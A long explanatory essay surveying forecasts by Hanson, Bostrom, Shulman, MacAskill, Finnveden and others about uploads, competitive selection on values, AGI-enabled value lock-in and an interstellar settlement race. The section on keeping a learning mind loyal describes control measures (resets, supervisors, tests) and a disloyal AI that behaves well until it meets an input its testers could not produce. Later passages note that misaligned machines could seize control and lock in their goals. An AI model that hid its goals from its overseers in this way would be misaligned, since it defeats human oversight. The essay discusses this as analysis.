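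A loyal group could also limit its own numbers. If a clan invents a better way to train itself and copies itself without restraint, the extra workers drive down their own wages. The members of a superorganism would hold back because they all wanted the group to profit, without needing the patents and courts that ordinary inventors rely on to prevent unlicensed copying. In the short run, then, competition can favor a lineage that makes fewer copies than it could afford.

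Shulman expects war and rivalry between states to weaken any ban on superorganisms. He imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 percent of its own population. Citizens who care about their own survival would face a 90 percent chance of death if their state attacked. A superorganism could treat the same loss as routine deletion, use the spoils of war to build new hardware, and run new copies on it. This would make it dangerous to its neighbours, but the example depends on it predicting the retaliation accurately and on enough factories surviving to replace the dead.

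In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that the benefits of shared values outweigh the drawbacks. He points out that values are more closely shared within a single animal's brain than across a family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. A mind's values may also be hard to separate from the rest of it, so copies that adapt to different jobs will tend to develop different values. A group can stop its workers' values from diverging by repeatedly replacing the workers with copies of one central member, but it then loses most of what they learn because nobody knows how to merge their memories. Hanson also thinks people are already well adapted to loyal teamwork, so adapting them further might reduce another ability, such as mental agility.

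Hanson thinks contracts could achieve most of the same gains. An upload could agree, before copying itself, that the copy would run only as long as it could pay its way. Competition would then favour people who keep such bargains calmly, and few of them would need to be devoted to a group. He concedes that all the workers in one trade might be copies of one highly trained upload, which would make it easier for them to cooperate.

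His objections are stronger against one superorganism that covers the world than against many of moderate size. The dispute matters less for the question of motives, because under both forecasts being calm about one's own deletion is an advantage. One commenter on Hanson's reply observed that a superorganism needs its members to hold particular values more than it needs their values to be identical. If every member puts the group's orders above its own life, members can differ about everything else, so at this stage they need not lose other tastes, such as a love of opera.

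Regularly replacing minds with saved copies would preserve their motives for a while, since a saved copy has the same motives each time it starts. But a group that refused all changes to its saved copies would fall behind groups that accepted them. Shulman expects competition to push groups to adopt changes that raise output, even at the risk of insanity or altered values. He thinks the eventual population might seem worthless to the people who began the process.

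### Minds that hire out their faculties

Bostrom's 2004 essay then describes a time when engineers can separate the parts of an uploaded mind. Uploads may well want this done. *3. Uploading*, a forum essay, argues that uploads would have ordinary human desires, including for power and security, so they would compete to make themselves cleverer. Those who fell behind would be at the mercy of the winners. Uploads that began with human motives would therefore have a reason to change into something less human.

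In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, engineers isolate the parts of a mind that handle language, arithmetic or planning, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. An upload can then rent an excellent arithmetic module when it does its accounts, instead of paying to maintain a mediocre one of its own. If a thousand uploads each use their language faculty a tenth of the time, about a hundred shared modules could serve them all, provided their use is spread evenly over time.

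The same calculation applies to each remaining faculty. Eventually an upload could hire an executive module to read its goals and manage its affairs better than it could itself. Some uploads would prefer to keep doing their own thinking, which Bostrom compares to growing your own vegetables or knitting your own cardigans. He expects more efficient competitors to displace these uploads.

Uploads could lose consciousness without wanting to. Bostrom accepts that an upload could be conscious, but consciousness may depend on many faculties working together in a single mind. An upload that had outsourced every faculty might be no more than a list of goals and some contracts. Its goals might still include love and music, but there would be nobody left to enjoy them.

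The economy could keep growing without human customers. A mine could sell iron to a robot factory that sold its robots back to the mine. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy* describes a similar drift, in which humans gradually lose all control of economic activity.

*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) lists people's inability to become mindless outsourcers among the present limits that protect human nature. It also compares artificial minds that are free of any duty to respect human life to "Spiegelman's monsters", viral RNA molecules that the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues kept in test tubes in the 1960s. The molecules no longer had to infect a cell, because the tubes supplied everything they needed to reproduce. After 74 transfers from tube to tube, they had lost more than four-fifths of their length and copied themselves faster. A mind that can rent all its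 faculties is in a similar position, since it maintains faculties of its own that it no longer needs.

But the comparison assumes that a mind's parts are as easy to discard as unused genes. Bostrom admits that a language module might have to fit a particular mathematics module, and both might have to fit the executive. If so, bundles of modules the size of a human mind might remain the most efficient arrangement. He knows of no strong reason to count on this, though there is no strong reason to rule it out either. People already hire experts to do much of their thinking about law and medicine, but they still need to understand enough to choose an expert and notice bad advice.

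### Lives that hold only work

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are still conscious, but they have no love, games or jokes because those who work all the time can make more copies of themselves. At subsistence wages, an hour of play uses as much computer time as an hour of work and earns nothing. Suppose two clans are equally skilled, but one spends 5 percent of its running time on music and the other spends none. If both put all their earnings into more copies, the unmusical clan has an advantage of about 5 percent per generation. If it started as one in a million of the population, it would reach half in about 270 generations.

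The obvious objection is that people work badly without rest and pleasure. Hanson expects working uploads to have leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, and argues that productive people are happier. Copying weakens this objection, because one upload could take a long holiday and then be copied a million times, with each copy working for a few hours before it ended. Each worker would remember enjoying the holiday and look forward to another, but almost none of the total hours lived would include any enjoyment.

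Such workers would still have human final goals and drives, at least at first. They would lose a drive, such as the desire for holidays, only if engineers found that minds without it worked even better. Hanson expects some change of this kind even in the first era. He thinks tweaks are unlikely to remove whole human abilities, but might reduce the inclination towards art, sex or parenting. No population on record has lacked all three inclinations.

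Bostrom also considers a reason for hope. Many things people value seem wasteful, but may have evolved because the waste demonstrates ability. A peacock with a huge tail shows that it can find food and escape predators in spite of the tail. Similarly, making good jokes or playing the violin shows abilities that a less capable person couldn't fake. If future minds still needed to impress partners, employers or allies, competition might preserve art and play.

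Bostrom gives three reasons for doubting it. First, much of the costly display in nature comes from competition for mates, and technologically advanced beings may reproduce without sex. Second, they may have more efficient ways to prove their abilities. Bostrom notes that professional lenders look at financial records rather than expensive suits and watches, and he expects auditors to be able to test a mind in simulations or read its source code. Third, a costly display need not be worth having. People have shown off by fighting and by destroying their own property in front of rivals.

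Hanson's picture of clans supports the doubt about easier proof. He expects uploads to show off less than people do, partly because they are poor and partly because others already know their clan so well. An employer who has hired ten thousand copies of the same woman learns little from hearing the next one play the violin. He also expects clans to pay a few young members to do impressive things that many older copies can boast about. Art would survive in that case, but a clan would need only one violinist, while a human population of the same size might have thousands.

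Display could still matter for qualities that don't show up in records, such as a mind's ability to respond to a situation nobody has faced before. An improvised joke is good evidence of that ability, and neither an old test nor a clan's reputation can fully replace it. The need for such evidence might preserve wit, but it is harder to see how it would preserve a love of gardening that nobody else sees.

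### Designed minds and inherited designs

Uploads could also lose to minds that were not copied from a brain. Hanson forecast an era of uploads because he assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when uploading arrived. That assumption, based on the rate of progress he saw before 2016, now looks doubtful. By 2026, language models could hold conversations and write software, while nobody had emulated even a fly. If designed minds can already do most work when the first person uploads, employers may never have a reason to make millions of uploads.

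Even if uploads came first, they may not remain the best workers available for a million years. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects machines to surpass humans at almost every task eventually, though it may take centuries. An upload has to run a copy of a whole brain, including parts that a particular job doesn't need. Once a designed mind could do the job for less than it costs to run that brain, employers wouldn't pay an upload enough to cover its running costs. Uploads would then be in the position Hanson expects for biological humans after the first uploads, unable to earn a living but perhaps comfortable on their investments.

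The main counter-argument is that old designs are hard to replace. Hanson expects the most entrenched features of human minds to last longest, including those that support social life, those that embody standards everyone shares, and those that humans have in common with most mammals. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, likewise warn that interfering with complex evolved systems we poorly understand often fails or makes things worse.

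Changing one part of a mind quickly gets harder as more parts depend on it. Suppose each of those other parts has an independent 95 percent chance of still working after the change. With 20 such parts, the chance that all of them still work is about 36 percent. With 100, it is about 0.6 percent, which is too low to justify the attempt if the engineer has only one patient.

An engineer with a thousand copies could expect about six successes from the same change. Because the failed copies could be deleted, complexity would protect human nature much less. But the engineer would still have to recognise the successes. An afternoon of tests would show whether a copy could speak, but might miss a slow loss of judgement or of the ability to keep friends. Traits that take years to fail visibly would be safer from such experiments, although a mind running at a thousand times human speed could live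 through those years in days.

The anthropologist Jerome Barkow expects old traits to last for a different reason. In Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won't Go Away* (2014), part of a debate with Hanson about alien civilisations, he argues that evolution can be very slow when a trait already works well, because there is no pressure to change it. Hanson had written that aliens a million or a billion years ahead of us should reflect their final environment far more than their original one. The two positions are compatible if some features keep working in every environment. For example, the genetic code has hardly changed in over three billion years, although organisms have changed almost everything they build with it.

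All these arguments are about altering an existing mind, so they apply less to replacing it with a new kind of mind that can do its work. Cars replaced horses without anyone having to redesign the horse, so the intricacy of its anatomy didn't matter. But cars had to fit the existing roads, because so much else depended on them. A designed mind entering an economy of uploads would likewise have to use their language, honour their contracts and meet their standards of politeness for as long as uploads were important customers.

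Entrenchment may preserve mostly behaviour. Minds that trade with each other depend on what their partners do, so they can demand honesty without caring whether a partner feels shame when it lies. They have no such reason to preserve drives they don't rely on, such as a partner's private pleasure in music. Entrenchment is therefore a fairly good reason to expect distant descendants to behave in recognisable ways, but a much weaker reason to expect them to have human feelings.

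### When the changes would amount to alienness or extinction

During the era of intact copies, biological humans would become a small share of all minds and could die out. Caplan argues that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance would be about 40 percent per calendar year. His figure implies about a hundred generations a year. Uploads running at a thousand times human speed would go through only 40 generations of 25 years each in a year, which lowers the chance to about 18 percent. Both results depend on the 0.5 percent, which has no evidence behind it, but a small risk per generation adds up quickly at these speeds. Even if biological humans died out, human-type minds would carry on as uploads.

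| Sense of "alien" or "extinct" | When it would first apply |
|---|---|
| Behaviour unlike any known person's | Intact copies, if spurs' calm about ending counts as alien |
| A population unlike any on record | Intact copies, when a few hundred clans do most of the work |
| Alien drives | Rebuilt minds, when engineers remove a drive that everyone has had |
| Alien final goals | Rebuilt or designed minds that want nothing except output or copies |
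| Alien feeling, or none | Outsourced minds, or designed minds that were never conscious |
| The species turns into another | Rebuilt minds, after many small changes |
| Human-type minds hold a falling share | When modules or designed minds multiply faster than uploads |
| Human-type minds vanish | When they can neither earn their keep nor live on property |
| The lineage ends | At none of these stages, since modules and designed minds are descendants too |

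Shulman's superorganisms don't have their own row in the table because they mostly spread an attitude that some people already hold. They matter to the next stage because they would supply willing subjects on whom engineers could learn to rebuild a mind. Designed minds could bring about the later changes even if none of the earlier ones had happened. Bostrom's remedy is a single world authority that controls how minds compete. It would have to be in place before uploads that kept their old tastes became too poor to matter.

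## Whether values could be kept unchanged for a million years

A world authority that restrained competition for a few centuries would only postpone the outcome Hanson predicts. To affect the year one million, it would have to keep roughly the same aims for about three times as long as our species has existed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that this would be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim only that such stability would be feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would bring it about.

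By their definition, a feature is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. Values could therefore be locked in while still changing, for example if a government had bound itself to follow a particular process of debate wherever it led.

Any agent with goals has a reason to protect them. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik repeats an example in which an arsonist wants to make a book-loving agent enjoy burning books. The agent would resist, because its later self would destroy what it now loves. Some people also want to protect human nature itself. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel suggests asking whether any future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare.

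### Storing a set of aims

Writing already lets people influence the distant future, but the people who wrote the Bible can't tell us what they think of dilemmas created by new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an upload of a founder or a designed mind that had spent years asking the founders how a phrase such as "preserving democracy" applied to awkward cases.

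Digital copies can stay accurate because each bit is either 0 or 1, so a machine can compare several copies and restore the value most of them share. Suppose a mind takes 10¹⁵ bits to store, on hardware so poor that each copy of each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, a machine corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, a bit is lost if two of its copies flip in the same year, which happens to about three bits in a million, or three billion bits in the first year. With 17 copies, nine have to flip in the same year, and the chance of even one wrong bit in a million years is about 2 percent.

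Engineers have codes that achieve the same with far less duplication. Similar methods protect calculations as well as stored data, and the extra hardware they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. A meteor strike on a computer would destroy every bit in it at once, so an institution would keep copies in many parts of the world, and eventually on other planets, and replace any it lost. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their case solid, and it is hard to fault.

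### Keeping a learning mind loyal

A stored mind does nothing until somebody runs it, and then it begins to learn. Bostrom's 2004 essay on human evolution distinguishes copying errors, which engineers can prevent, from changes they may not be able to prevent, which come through growth, learning and recombination (joining parts of different minds to make a new one). Error correction only guarantees that a program runs as written, and a mind running as written can still change its opinion after reading a book.

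Finnveden and colleagues accept that keeping values stable is the less certain part of their case. Human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Designers could leave out some of these influences, but any useful mind must keep learning about the world. If its goals are spread among its habits and intuitions, as human goals seem to be, new experience might alter them. The concepts behind a goal can also shift. A mind told to protect "people" would have to decide whether uploads, spurs and rented language modules counted.

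One proposal for keeping an institution's values unchanged is to give the most authority to the digital minds that have learned the least. The institution frequently resets minds that do routine work to a tested state. Minds whose jobs require long experience work under supervisors who know less about the job but can recognise a dangerous decision. For hard questions, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original mind, describes the situation to them in different ways, and has them discuss what to do. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

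The institution would also test its minds in simulated emergencies and inspect their internal workings. A disloyal mind might still behave well until it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Supervisors would have to take over whenever such an input appeared. The institution could also stop anyone from hearing an argument that reliably turned minds against it. At the extreme, it could end philosophy or all technological progress. Many of these methods would be cruel if the minds were conscious, as the paper acknowledges, but an unscrupulous government might use them anyway.

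These precautions work best in a world that hardly changes. A judge restored from a backup made in the year 3000 would have to learn almost a million years of history before ruling on a dispute in the year one million, and whoever summarized that history could influence the ruling. Other copies of the judge could supervise the summary, but they would need to learn the history too.

Tomasik thinks it would be hard to keep goals fixed. He expects AGI may take the form of a society of interacting parts, like an economy, with no overall set of goals that anyone could write down and store. Goals are also easier to edit in software than in brains, so without a vigorous effort to preserve them, they might change faster than human goals do. A mind that wanted to improve itself would also have to judge whether a smarter successor shared its goals, perhaps quickly, because rivals were improving too.

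Hanson made a related objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias about MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but programmers change what it does and it steadily deteriorates. These are fair examples of what happens by default, but they are weaker evidence about an institution whose main purpose is stability. Such an institution could restore its founder from a backup whenever it faced a difficult decision, which no firm has ever done.

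### A power that nobody can overthrow

Even a perfectly loyal institution could lose a war. Finnveden and colleagues therefore consider why governments have fallen in the past, and whether the same causes would threaten a power that was already dominant and could make as many loyal AI workers as it wanted:

- **Conquest.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. A world government would have no other countries to fear.
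- **Ageing and death.** New leaders bring new ideas, but a digital leader would not have to die. It is unclear how much difference this would make. Caplan thinks that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, whereas an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing.
- **New technology.** Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would end once people had invented everything important.
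- **Rebellion.** Rulers depend on soldiers and police, who can change sides. A government whose soldiers and police were loyal machines would not have this weakness.

Natural disasters threaten such a government less than they threaten people. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger the whole world mainly because dust blocks sunlight and crops fail. Digital minds could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

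The government would also have to watch its subjects. In 2022, it cost ten dollars an hour to rent eight chips that together could probably do at least as much computation as a human brain. Finnveden and his co-authors expect the price to fall so far that a government could assign every person an AI watcher as capable as a human. They doubt that this would be necessary. The government might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space, although settlers who had already left would be much harder to control.

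They are less sure about computer security. Identical guards have identical flaws, so an attack that worked on one might work on all of them. The 17 copies in the earlier calculation protect a mind against random failures, but not against an enemy who found a flaw they all share.

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, and build every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It would also store copies of the original AGI and use them to check later versions. The government might then not need to watch the public, because it could design new citizens who approved of it. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself.

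This plan doesn't require a single ruler. Two countries could build their armies to obey the same treaty, if each could inspect the other's machines. Or defending territory might become so much easier than attacking it that every power kept whatever it held when the technology matured.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested a more peaceful way the balance of values could last. Machines may adopt their owners' values more faithfully than children or employees do, and more of the world's income may come from investment. If so, people with a given set of values might keep the same share of the world's wealth on average. Tomasik replies that some investments do much better than others, and that coalitions take wealth from their rivals when they can. Christiano agrees that only the average share would stay constant.

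But a share of wealth that stays constant on average can still fall to zero. If shares rise and fall at random, and nobody who loses everything can recover, the holders of 10 percent of the world's wealth have about a 10 percent chance of eventually owning all of it and a 90 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Over a million years, even fair competition could eliminate most of the values present at the start.

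Hanson doubts that any power will become dominant enough to begin with. He thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book comes close, and he has long been sceptical of it. This is Bostrom's scenario, in which one AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity. MacAskill argues in his 2025 essay that a small lead could be enough, because AI that speeds up its own improvement would turn a slight advantage into an overwhelming one.

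### How small the yearly risk must be

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because values might be locked in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". A simple calculation at least shows how reliable an institution would have to be to keep values unchanged for a million years.

Let *h* be the chance in any year of a decisive change, meaning one that destroys the institution or replaces its aims. If *h* is constant, the chance of no such change in *T* years is

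*e*^(−*hT*).

For an even chance over a million years, *h* must be ln 2 divided by a million, or about 7 in 10 million.

| Yearly chance of a decisive change | Chance of none in a million years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Effectively zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 1.4 million | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |

No human institution has come close to keeping its values unchanged for a million years. MacAskill notes that the liberal values in the US Constitution have lasted for about 250 years in a recognisable form. An institution with an even chance of lasting 250 years has a yearly risk of about 0.28 percent, which is about 4,000 times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. Natural disasters alone might be too frequent. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance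 per century of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilisation. That is about 1 in a million per year, so even with no other dangers, the chance of lasting a million years would be only about 37 percent. A digital civilisation would need to be sturdier than ours, and Finnveden and colleagues think it would be.

It would also be hard to know whether an institution was reliable enough. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that *h* was below 7 in 10 million, observers would need to see about 4.3 million years without a failure. A thousand simulated copies of the institution, each running a thousand times faster than the real world, could accumulate that much experience in a little over four years. But they would face only the dangers the programmers had thought to include.

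For a mind that often modifies itself, the number of modifications may matter more than the number of years. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which doesn't prove its modifications correct is bound to fail over a billion of them, because each one carries its own chance of failure. To have even odds of surviving a billion modifications, the AI would need the chance of failure per modification to be below 7 in 10 billion. Yudkowsky therefore wants AI systems to prove that each modification preserves their goals. Tomasik doubts that anyone could prove this for minds that learn as today's AI systems do, because people can't interpret much of their inner workings.

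The odds are better if *h* falls over time. MacAskill describes rulers who secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last, the seventeenth takes them past a million years. They would have an even chance of getting that far if they had a 96 percent chance of surviving each period. For that, the yearly risk would have to halve from each period to the next, falling from about 0.4 percent in the first decade to about 6 in 100 million in the last. Better technology might reduce the risk that quickly for a while, but nobody knows whether it could do so sixteen times.

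Uncertainty about *h* also makes long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a well-designed institution would have a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million, and a 50 percent chance that some overlooked flaw makes it 1 in 1,000. The institution has about a 50 percent chance of lasting a million years, because it would almost certainly survive at the lower risk. If its yearly risk were known to be the average of the two, about 1 in 2,000, it would almost certainly fail. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether extreme stability is possible. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could remove any internal cause of drift it wanted to.

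### Banning dangerous variants, or changing what pays

An authority might be able to prevent Bostrom's bad outcomes, a world of drab workers or one of unconscious modules, without freezing everyone's values. It might only have to stop the creatures responsible from taking over, most obviously by preventing them from arising. If every dangerous type began as a copying error, error correction would be enough to do that.

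Bostrom thinks an attempt to keep values unchanged would fail even if copying were perfect, because learning and recombination would still produce new kinds of mind. A ban on new variants also wouldn't stop those people alive today who, as uploads, would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. To stop them, an authority would have to find out what everyone wants, then forbid certain existing people from copying themselves because of what they want.

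His alternative is to let such people exist but change what is rewarded, so that their way of life no longer lets them multiply faster. The authority could tax activities that increase numbers at the expense of everything worthwhile, subsidise worthwhile ones, and change the law to protect people who pursue them. Suppose again that two clans are equally skilled, but one spends 5 percent of its time on music and the other spends none, so the musical clan earns 95 units for every 100 the unmusical clan earns. A 5 percent tax on the unmusical clan would make their incomes equal. If the clans were the same size and the authority gave the proceeds to the musical clan, a 2.5 percent tax would be enough.

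The tax would have to be accurate or err in favour of the musicians. If it were 4.9 percent and none of the proceeds went to the musicians, the unmusical clan would keep an advantage of about 0.1 percent. With that advantage, the clan would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 14,000 generations, well within the 40,000 human generations in a million years. The authority would therefore need to keep measuring the results and adjusting the rate.

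The authority would also have to identify what it was paying for. A clan that cared only about descendants could play the violin for as many hours as the subsidy required and feel nothing. Hanson's argument about mobs and governments implies that clans would do this. Unless the authority can examine minds directly, Bostrom's policy can more easily make art and play common than preserve the love of them.

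Rival powers would undermine the policy. If one country taxed its unmusical clans and another didn't, the second could put more of its income into growth. Its rivals could abandon their taxes to keep up, or they could decline. Either way, competition among countries would bring back the selection that each had abolished at home. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could carry out the policy. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world government, a lasting alliance, or a shared moral code with effective means of enforcement.

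The policy doesn't require freezing values completely, because people could go on learning and arguing as long as the rules of competition held. Finnveden and his co-authors similarly suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those it endorses, such as changes that come from voting or moral reflection. But the survival calculation still applies to the rules, and a voting public could repeal them.

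*What We Owe the Future* proposed that humanity spend centuries debating its values before settling space, under institutions strong enough to limit competition. Hanson argues that any authority with that much power could itself impose permanent values, and that central control would probably make the world's values converge much faster than competition would. Competition might also make values permanent if it continued in a stable universe until the fittest values prevailed. The desire for descendants that Hanson predicts would then be as permanent as any value a dictator could impose.

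### Decay and aliens

Hanson dislikes the idea of stopping evolution partly because he expects decay. In *On Evolved Values*, he imagines a civilisation slowly falling further short of the influence it could have had as it clings to its inherited values. A commenter on his 2022 post lists some ways firms decay: founders leave, trade secrets leak, and success makes the survivors arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent.

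Backups would let an institution restore its founders and repair damaged records, but it is harder to see how they would prevent bureaucracy, since every new layer of supervisors adds more officials. Software deteriorates partly because the systems around it change, so a program that stays the same eventually stops working with them. Those systems would change less if technology had matured. But a government that stopped progress early to protect its values would miss discoveries it might need later, including how to leave Earth.

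Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because even a completely stagnant society could survive that long. On their view, a civilisation could decay in Hanson's sense, by falling far short of its potential, and still have the same values after a million years. Decay would end lock-in only if the mechanisms that kept the institution loyal also decayed.

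Hanson's other objection is that no ruler of Earth would be safe forever. He expects humanity to meet "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand quickly and visibly change whatever they occupy, in roughly a billion years. A civilisation that had stopped evolving could be weaker than they were. If the average wait were a billion years and the chance of contact were the same every year, the chance of meeting them within the first million years would be about 1 in 1,000. Finnveden and his co-authors also expect the wait to be billions of years, and think aliens would be the most likely cause of a lock-in ending if it lasted that long. This is a good reason to doubt that values could be kept unchanged forever, but it hardly affects the forecast for the year one million.

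### Whose values would last

If someone made values permanent, those values would resemble ours only if they still resembled ours at that point. Tomasik doubts that they will. He imagines a scientifically minded mammal of 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that they will keep getting longer forever. People who expect the growth of compassion in recent centuries to continue may be making the same mistake. He also thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if, of all the creatures that have lived on Earth, those of the twenty-first century were the ones whose values lasted. Values might therefore become almost completely alien before anyone made them permanent.

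The coincidence is less remarkable if the means of fixing values become available soon. MacAskill thinks AGI will probably arrive this century, which would give people alive then an opportunity that no earlier generation had. He estimates that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. This figure is his judgement and isn't based on a model.

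Even values fixed this century might not be typical human values. MacAskill thinks people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A sadist's motives are within the human range, but a ruling class of copies of one sadist would be unlike any on record. People could also modify themselves so that no evidence could shake their religion or their loyalty to a party. Others might do it under social pressure, to prove that they would always hate whatever their community hated. If engineers fail to give AGI the goals they intend, Finnveden and his co-authors think machines with unintended goals would probably end up in charge. These machines could make their goals permanent by the same means.

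Values could also be fixed most of the time and still change over a million years. Suppose an unsettled world has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of falling under a stable regime, and a stable regime has a 1 in a million chance each year of collapsing. In the long run, some stable regime would be in place about 99 percent of the time. But a regime that began today would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, and its successor might have quite different values.

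A regime can also preserve its rules without preserving human motives. A constitution can require elections for a million years while the voters become unrecognisable to humans. The surest way to preserve human motives would be to preserve human minds and let uploads of ordinary people judge how the world should change. But Finnveden and his co-authors point out that human minds drift in ways a designed mind need not, and that copies of one person might quarrel because each would care about its own happiness. They expect designed minds to give a founder more control over the future. A founder who cared most about permanence would therefore have reason to let less human minds judge instead.

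## Whether other values can keep pace in a race to settle space

Settlers who leave for other stars may be beyond the reach of any government on Earth, and their descendants might compete for territory with nobody to set the rules. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled such a race mathematically, and his 2008 chapter used the model to describe life in the year one million. He argued that the fastest settlers would fill the frontier. If being the fastest required settlers to care only about speed, the frontier would have no place for love, play or music.

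### Seeds and oases

In the model, useful resources are concentrated at "oases", such as stars, with near-empty space between them. Settlers launch a seed, which could be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. If it reaches an empty oasis, it builds mines, factories and launchers from local materials, and the colony eventually launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson assumes making many stops is the fastest way to cover a great distance.

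Five functions describe the settlers' circumstances:

- The oasis function gives the number of oases of each type at each place and time.
- The growth function gives a colony's resources after a certain time at a certain type of oasis.
- The cost function gives the price of a seed, which depends on features such as its speed and how well it withstands collisions.
- The mortality function gives the rate at which seeds fail on the way.
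- The targeting function gives the chance that a seed wins and holds an oasis when others may have got there first.

In the 1998 version, the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the colony's resources at launch after fixed costs, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive.

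Settlers at the very front move as fast as they can without dying out, so *G*, the average number of successors per colony, is exactly 1 there. Suppose a colony could build 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survived the journey. Two would arrive on average, so the number of colonies at the front would double each generation. But settlers who left earlier, with only 500 seeds, would still have one survivor on average and would pull ahead. Settlers keep leaving earlier until each colony averages one successor, as in a stable population of plants that scatter thousands of seeds.

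Behind the front, settlers also have to worry about finding an oasis empty. The strategy equation describes their best choice:

*U*(here, now) = the highest possible value of *G* × *Q* × *U*(there, later).

*U* is the value of founding a colony at a given place and time, and *Q* is the chance that an arriving seed finds a free oasis. The settlers choose how long to wait, how far to go, how fast to travel and how tough to make their seeds. The flow equation multiplies the rate at which one generation occupies oases by *G* and *Q* to get the rate for the next, with a correction for the way settlers spread out. The two equations have to be consistent, because the best strategy depends on how crowded space is, and the crowding depends on everyone's strategies.

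Settlers with slower strategies fall behind the frontier. Hanson calls those who remain there "rapacious" and "hardscrapple", meaning that they use up their surroundings and have no luxuries. They grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. They would also devote a great deal of resources to making their seeds tougher. If the risk per light-year is constant and only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving that risk raises the chance of survival to one in a million.

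The 1998 paper concludes that settlers at the front would mainly value whatever kept them there, but its equations only require them to behave as if they did. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson says he can describe only certain physical aspects of the settlers' lives and that it is hard to say much about their minds. Those minds might be much larger or smaller than ours, and a single seed might carry one mind or the information to build trillions. He adds that settlers could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives.

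Hanson describes two kinds of settler that could behave this way. Some might have fixed habits, such as launching seeds a set number of years after landing. Others might want to win the race above all else and calculate how to do it. The calculators would cope better where oases were unevenly spread. But even they would not need to desire descendants directly, since they could race out of curiosity or religious duty.

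Hanson estimates at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 percent of descendants, which he thinks would be very good for a forecast so far ahead. This estimate is his judgement, and it allows up to a 95 percent chance that the model describes fewer than 5 percent of descendants. He also offers the model as a baseline for comparison, even if its assumptions turn out to be badly wrong.

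### Life behind the front

The figure is only 5 percent partly because few descendants may live near the front. If settlers had filled a sphere with a radius of 100,000 light-years, the outermost 1,000 light-years would contain about 3 percent of its volume. Most of the population could therefore live where the race had ended long ago.

Hanson's expectations for the region behind the frontier changed. His 1998 paper compared the settlers to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Those who fell behind would hurry after the front, and few would remain. In an email discussion of the model, Wei Dai suggested that only regions near a border would be under pressure for speed, so their interiors might stay almost untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted this would last. Another correspondent suggested that mutations would produce squatters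 who settled down behind the pioneers. Hanson found this plausible but said he had not modelled it.

By 2008, he thought such settlers were likely. A lineage can remain competitive at the front even if it occasionally leaves a tiny fraction of its resources at oases far behind. The settlers who stay can develop those oases and send seeds to empty ones nearby. Interstellar travel takes so many resources that even a moderately developed oasis could repel invaders with fewer than an invasion would require, so the first settlers to stay could keep their territory.

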